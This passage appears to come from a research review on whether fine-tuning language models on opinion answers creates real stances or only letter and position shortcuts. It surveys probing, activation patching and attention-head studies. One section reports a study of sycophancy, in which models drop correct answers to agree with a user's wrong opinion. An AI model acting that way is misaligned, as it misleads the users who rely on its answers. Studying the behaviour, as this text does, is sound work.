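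Both tests still restrict the model's answers, since the Reddit test measures the probabilities of three fixed verdicts and the game offers a list of actions. Nie and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing advice, dialogue and longer writing next. Their results show that training on ratings can affect other structured choices about related content, but not what the trained models would write if someone asked them for advice about a loan.

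### Explanations after training on sports teams

An experimenter can also ask a model to explain its answer in its own words. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, did this with models trained on seemingly non-political preferences. One copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct learned to answer "What's your favorite sports team?" with teams from the American South, and another learned to answer with teams from coastal states. Each copy had just under 100 training examples. The targets were team names, so the training did not reward any letter or digit.

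Terry expected the Southern model to become more conservative and the coastal model more liberal. He tested this with nine questions chosen in advance, such as how much the model supported immigration on a scale of 0–9, and read the probabilities of the five most likely first tokens. The original model put at least 95% of its probability on one digit for eight of the nine questions. The fine-tuned models spread their answers more widely, and sometimes the centre of the distribution shifted by several points. Both occasionally answered 1 on support for gay marriage, where the original almost always answered 9. They often answered 0 on support for ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, compared with 5 for the original.

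But the two fine-tuned models resembled each other, and neither clearly leaned liberal or conservative, so the teams' region seems to have had little influence. Someone who trained only the Southern model and looked only at its support for gay marriage might have reported a conservative shift.

Terry then inserted some of the unusual ratings as the model's previous answer, asked why it had chosen that number, and collected 50 explanations for each. The original model sorted these explanations into five categories.

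| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Justification | The model defends the number coherently |
| Contradiction | The explanation supports a very different number |
| Reversal | The model states that it meant another number |
| Non-answer | The model discusses the subject but does not explain the number |
| Incoherent | The text is random or off the subject |

To explain its rating of 1 for gay marriage, the Southern model wrote in one reply that it did not support gay marriage, in another that the answer should have been 9, and in a third that marriage equality was "a basic human right". A model that opposed gay marriage would probably defend the rating consistently, so most of these replies are evidence against such a stance. The coastal model was incoherent more often, and it justified its answers less often even when Terry excluded the incoherent ones.

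The way Terry collected the explanations may have encouraged some of the reversals. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a reply from the model Claude Opus 4.1. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added a pattern for "bread" to the model's activations before the word, the model accepted it as intentional. A model may therefore disown an answer it was unlikely to give.

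For Terry's models, the important factor is probably how unlikely the number was, not the fact that it was inserted. A language model computes the same thing from the same text whether it sampled the last token or an experimenter inserted it. If the Southern model gives a rating of 1 only occasionally, a reversal may just agree with its usual answer. Reporting the probability of each number alongside the share of reversals would make the explanations easier to interpret.

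This can't be the whole explanation, because the fine-tuned models also had trouble explaining ordinary ratings. When Terry asked about ratings that matched the original model's usual ones, such as 9 for gay marriage, the fine-tuned models' explanations fell into a similar mix of categories. The original model almost always justified such ratings, typically after a disclaimer that an AI has no personal opinions. This suggests that fine-tuning made the models worse at explaining any rating, so the confused explanations aren't evidence that the shifted ratings in particular are shallow.

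Terry offers two possible reasons for the shifted ratings. The training may have taught the models to express opinions at all, since every example had an unambiguous preference as its answer, or it may have made them less coherent, so that the wider spread of ratings is mostly noise. In either case, survey answers could change without the model adopting a new political stance or learning a habit from survey labels. The same side effects could mix with the intended effects of opinion fine-tuning. A control model trained on unrelated preferences would show how large the side effects are.

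### Models that can describe the rule they learned

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, found that training on short answers sometimes produces something a model can express in another form, though the experiments so far give reasons to doubt this. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices made by 100 imaginary agents. One example asked the model to imagine being Macbeth and shopping for a condo. Each agent always chose between two things of the same kind that differed in the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos.

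For each agent, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100. The agent chose whichever option had the higher weighted sum:

```
score of an option = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅
```

Here x₁ to x₅ are the option's normalised attributes. An agent with a large negative weight for ceiling height would prefer low ceilings, all else being equal. The training data contained 50 choices per agent, 5,000 in all, but not the weights.

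The researchers first tested whether the models had learned the preferences. They collected new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights that best explained them. These weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, they then asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The prompts included none of the models' choices, so the models couldn't refer to them when answering.

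The reported weights correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models' reports correlated with those learned weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people like in a condo doesn't explain the result. Further training on accurate reports for half the agents raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also improved the models' reports about preferences for new agents that they had not learned from fine-tuning.

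A preference for labels or positions alone can't account for these reports, because it contains no information about ceiling heights and would not let a model choose according to 100 different sets of weights. The models had learned rules about the content of the options, and their reports reflected those rules to some extent, even though training had not rewarded answers in that form. This is evidence against the strong claim that training on choices can teach a model only how to choose.

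The description was far from complete, though, since a correlation of 0.54 means that the reported weights account for only about 29% of the variation in the learned ones. Plunkett and colleagues also don't claim that the models found their weights by introspection. Fine-tuning may have taught the models to make certain choices and, as a side effect, to give matching descriptions. This makes little difference to the question of format, because the content would have carried over either way.

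Several differences limit what the result shows about opinions. The models played named characters, and the request for weights named the same character and described the same kind of decision as the training. An opinion-tuned model would have to express the trained opinion when a user asks about schools without any such cue. GPT-4o is also much more capable than most of the models in the opinion experiments, and developers don't train chat models to stay neutral about features such as ceiling height. Finally, reporting a weight is a structured task. A model could report a weight of 20 out of 100 for security and still give the same financial advice as before.

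The training data also differed, which may matter even more. Each agent made 50 choices between options that varied in five attributes, so the choices contained detailed information about the rule behind them. A survey item repeated with the same options in the same order contains much less, and a model can fit some of the answers just by preferring certain labels. The success with condos therefore may not extend to models trained on fixed survey scales.

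Opinion researchers could borrow the method by training a model on choices between policies that vary in cost, coverage and who pays, randomizing the order of the options and the weight of each attribute. They could then ask the model in a new conversation what it cares about in a policy. Random weights would make the answer hard to predict from the model's views before training. Asking the model to write an argument for one of two new policies would test whether the learned preferences also affect its prose.

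## Looking inside the model for the letter and the judgment

In all the tests so far, researchers use a model's answers to infer what it has learned. They can also record its internal activations and look for signs that it chooses an option before it selects a letter. If these steps are separate, researchers should be able to tell which one fine-tuning changed.

### Probes, attention heads and patching

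At every layer, a language model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers, for each token in the prompt. Components called attention heads copy information from the hidden states of earlier tokens into those of later ones. The model computes its answer from the last token's hidden state, so the content of the options can affect the answer only through attention heads.

A linear probe is a classifier trained to predict a property, such as which option is right, from a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. Activation patching copies a hidden state, or part of one, from a run on one prompt into a run on another to see whether the answer changes. A probe can show that information is present in the hidden state, while patching tests whether that information affects the answer.

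### From an option's text to its letter

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) traced how the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model answers MMLU questions. A 7-billion-parameter version scored 32% when they compared the option texts but 26%, about the same as guessing, when it had to give the letter. It seems to have had some of the knowledge but not the symbol binding, the ability to link an answer to its letter.

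Most of the direct influence on the right letter's score came from 32 of the large model's 5,120 attention heads and 13 other components. In Lieberum and colleagues' account, heads they call content gatherers first bring information about the right option's text to the last token. "Correct letter" heads then use this information to find the matching letter in the list and raise its score, and some later heads appear to amplify the result.

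The correct letter heads seem to find the letter partly by using a feature that means roughly "the Nth item in a list". They can't find it by matching the option's text, because the model processes text from left to right and the hidden state at the letter B contains nothing about the text that follows. The feature only partially explained the heads' behaviour when the labels were random letters such as O, E, B and P, so the process is partly specific to A–D.

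The researchers also found heads that attend mostly to one fixed letter, whichever answer is right. A label preference could plausibly arise in such heads, but the researchers were studying how the model finds right answers and did not test this.

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, used patching to find where three smaller open models select the letter. They ran a question with the right answer at A and again with it at B. Then they copied the last token's hidden state from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. On a simple test task, Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, still answered A when the copied state came from before layer 24. It answered B when the state came from layer 24 or later, and a single attention head was responsible for most of this effect. A few heads in later layers then raised the score of the selected letter.

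Unusual labels added a step in some models. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, the hidden states of Olmo and a small Qwen model first favoured A–D, which weren't in the prompt, and switched to the right symbols several layers later. An opinion-tuned model might therefore choose the right option but still fail a test with new labels because this late conversion goes wrong.

Both studies concentrated on the last token. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, also trained probes on earlier tokens in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The probes could already identify the winning option at the line break after the last option, before the model reached the word "Answer". To find out what this early signal represented, they reassigned the letters but left the texts in place. The probe at the line break still identified the winning option's place in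 the list but could no longer predict its letter, while probes close to the answer predicted the letter but no longer identified the place.

These models therefore seem to choose an option first and then look up its letter. Finding a choice before the letter appears rules out a label preference, but the early signal identifies the option by its position, so it could still reflect a position preference or a judgment about content.

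### A judgment that is readable before the answer format

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, separate a yes-or-no judgment from the words that express it. In their main experiments, a model answers a factual question and then has to say whether its answer is correct. They take the hidden state just before this verdict, standardise it, and fit one direction using the Yes/No format:

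```
w = average state for correct answers − average state for incorrect answers
score = w · (hidden state)
```

The score is evaluated with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

The direction fitted on Yes/No also worked when "A" meant correct and "B" incorrect, when the letters had the opposite meanings, and when the model had to answer with a sentence. On average, its AUROC was within 0.009 of that of a direction fitted on each new format. A direction that only tracked the next letter would have failed when A and B swapped meanings.

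Most of the judgment was also readable before the prompt specified how to express it. The table shows averages over 14 model-dataset pairs, with a separate direction fitted at each point in the prompt.

| Point in the prompt | AUROC |
|---|---|
| After the proposed answer, before any question about it | 0.741 |
| After "Is the proposed answer correct?", before the answer format | 0.812 |
| Just before the verdict | 0.818 |

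About 98% of the final signal above the guessing level of 0.5 was present before the format instructions. About three-quarters was present before the model had to judge anything, so a probe can pick up information relevant to a judgment before the model has any reason to make it.

The direction was less reliable when the instructions reversed the meaning of the answers. When the question became "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", its AUROC fell to 0.650. To correct this, Jang and colleagues compared hidden states for the same input under different instructions. The differences lay mostly along a few directions, typically about eight, which form what they call the expression subspace. If the columns of a matrix E are these directions, the corrected direction is

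```
w_isolated = w − E Eᵀ w
```

With this correction, the AUROC on the negated question rose to 0.802. The method is "label-free" in the sense that finding E doesn't require knowing which answers are correct, although fitting w in the main experiments does.

This creates a problem for opinions, which have no correct answers. But Jang and colleagues also fitted w to the model's own Yes/No verdicts, which an opinion researcher could do. In cases where the model contradicted itself when the question was negated, the corrected direction, applied to the negated question, still predicted the original verdict with an AUROC of 0.953. In an opinion-tuned model, though, the original verdicts might come from a preference for "Yes", and the fitted direction would then include that preference. Fitting it to verdicts averaged over the original and negated wordings would reduce this risk.

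### Do "opinion heads" follow an answer or its letter?

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) investigated how a user's opinion can make a model give up a correct answer. The opinions are mistaken beliefs about facts, such as "I believe the answer is (B)", and the models were not fine-tuned on opinions. But the experiment also had to distinguish a signal about an answer from a signal about its letter.

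They ran each MMLU question in three versions: without an opinion, with a wrong opinion, and without an opinion but with the letters of the right option and a wrong one exchanged. The last two versions both change the letter the model gives, but only one of them does so through an opinion. The researchers copied the last token's state from the first version into each of the others, layer by layer, and measured how far this restored the original letter:

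```
recovery = (D_patched − D_changed) / (D_original − D_changed)
```

D is the score of the original letter minus the score of the new one. A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, patching the version with exchanged letters had almost no effect before layer 17. In the version with the user's opinion, recovery began to rise around layer 12, so the opinion reached the last token before the model selected an answer. Patching individual heads identified a small group of early heads, which Chen and colleagues call opinion heads, that mattered when there was an opinion but had little effect when only the letters changed. Disabling a few of them removed most of the model's agreement with wrong opinions but only slightly reduced its accuracy on questions without an opinion.

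These heads could still have been copying the letter B from the user's sentence. To test this, the researchers used TriviaQA, whose quiz questions have no answer options, and had the user suggest a wrong answer in words. The effects of the early heads correlated at 0.85 with their effects on the lettered questions, and eight of the ten most influential heads were the same. The overlap was just as large on the lettered questions when the user described a wrong option without using its letter or content words, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element".

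The heads therefore don't depend on letters or on copying a shared word. However, a matching set of heads doesn't show exactly what information they transmit. Chen and colleagues suggest it may be a reference to the user's preferred answer, which later heads use to retrieve the answer itself. The correlation fell to 0.27 when the user only asked "Are you sure?", so not every kind of pressure on an answer works through the same heads.

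An opinion-tuned model has no user's opinion to copy. Any stance it has is in its weights, so there is no reason to expect that stance to depend on these particular heads. The useful part for opinion research is the design, which compares the same components on questions with and without letters.

### A comparison for opinion fine-tuning

These methods suggest a way to distinguish a shortcut from a stance. A stance should change which option the model chooses, while a label preference should change the later step in which the model turns that choice into a letter.

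Suppose a researcher has an original model and a copy fine-tuned to favour education spending. The researcher gives the tuned model a question with the options "A. Support, B. Oppose", and gives the original the same question with the letters swapped, "B. Support, A. Oppose". The researcher then copies the last token's state from the tuned model into the original, one layer at a time, and repeats the experiment with the two option texts swapped in both prompts. The table gives the simplest predictions, assuming that the last token's state encodes the chosen option in earlier layers than its letter.

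| What training changed | State copied before the letter is selected | State copied afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for the label A | No change in the original model's answer | A in both experiments |
| Preference for the first option | First option in both | A in both |
| Stance for spending | "Support" in both | A, then B: the letter beside "support" in the tuned model's prompt |

The early states are more informative because, after the model has selected a letter, even a real stance is present only as an A or a B. To tell whether a stance is general or tied to the multiple-choice format, the researcher would also have to look for the same early change when the prompt asks for a view in ordinary prose, much as Chen and colleagues did with quiz questions.

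No published study seems to have made this comparison on an opinion-tuned model. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) uses patching on models that rate statements from 1 to 7, but it compares differently worded statements, not a model before and after opinion training. It also patches only the last position before the rating digit.

The closest comparison of models before and after training concerns authorship. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. Probes distinguished the two kinds of text well, but the models often failed to do so in their answers, and post-training made the answers worse on average. In two models, Laubrock copied hidden states between the versions before and after supervised fine-tuning. From the middle layers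 onwards, copying the states at positions after the text transferred the change in answers, but copying those of the text itself did not. Fine-tuning had mainly changed how these models used information about authorship to answer.

Laubrock then fine-tuned a base model, OLMo 2 7B, on 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,994 authorship questions with one-word answers. Different copies got correct answers, random answers, or answers based on the stereotype that formal writing comes from an AI. This small set of questions moved the model's judgments toward its training answers, but probes on the text itself changed little. After training on correct answers about news articles, the model judged newspaper and textbook passages better but tended to get chat messages backwards, apparently because features typical of AI-written news are more typical of human-written chats.

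This complicates the proposed comparison. The model's answers depended on features of the texts, so it had not simply learned to prefer one answer word, but the change was still in how it used information it already represented. An opinion-tuned model might likewise represent the arguments for and against school spending as before and learn only which side to favour. A late change is therefore not enough to identify a shortcut. The researcher also has to exchange the letters and check whether the change follows the letter or the content.

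### Why a readable judgment may not be used

A probe can find information that has no influence on the answer. Wong and colleagues tested for this by patching only the part of the hidden state that their probe used to identify the winning option. Patching this part at the line break after the options, where the probe had worked well, had almost no effect on the answer. It had a large effect only at the final token before the letter. Copying whole hidden states at the ends of the options usually changed the answer. The model was therefore using something in those states, but apparently not the part that the probe had found.

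Probes can also do well by detecting the wording of a text. In Laubrock's study, a classifier that counted words, without using a language model, separated the short chat messages at least as well as the probes did. The risk is greater with opinions, because almost any capable model represents the difference between an option that supports spending and one that opposes it. A probe trained to detect that difference would succeed even if the model had no preference.

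One way to avoid this is to train two copies of the model towards opposite views and give them the same questions. Both copies would represent what the options mean, but their choices should differ. If the early hidden states contain a stance, swapping them between the copies should reverse which view each copy chooses, whichever letters the options have.

Jang and colleagues provide some evidence that their models use the judgment direction, since adding it to the hidden state at a middle layer moved the verdicts towards "correct", while random directions had essentially no effect. The effect was larger when the "correct" response was labelled A. Each unit added raised that response's score, relative to the other response, by 1.30, compared with 0.46 when it was labelled B. The average, 0.88, is the part of the effect that follows the meaning in both formats. Half the difference, 0.42, could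 be a push towards the letter A, or the models may have been worse at using B for "correct".
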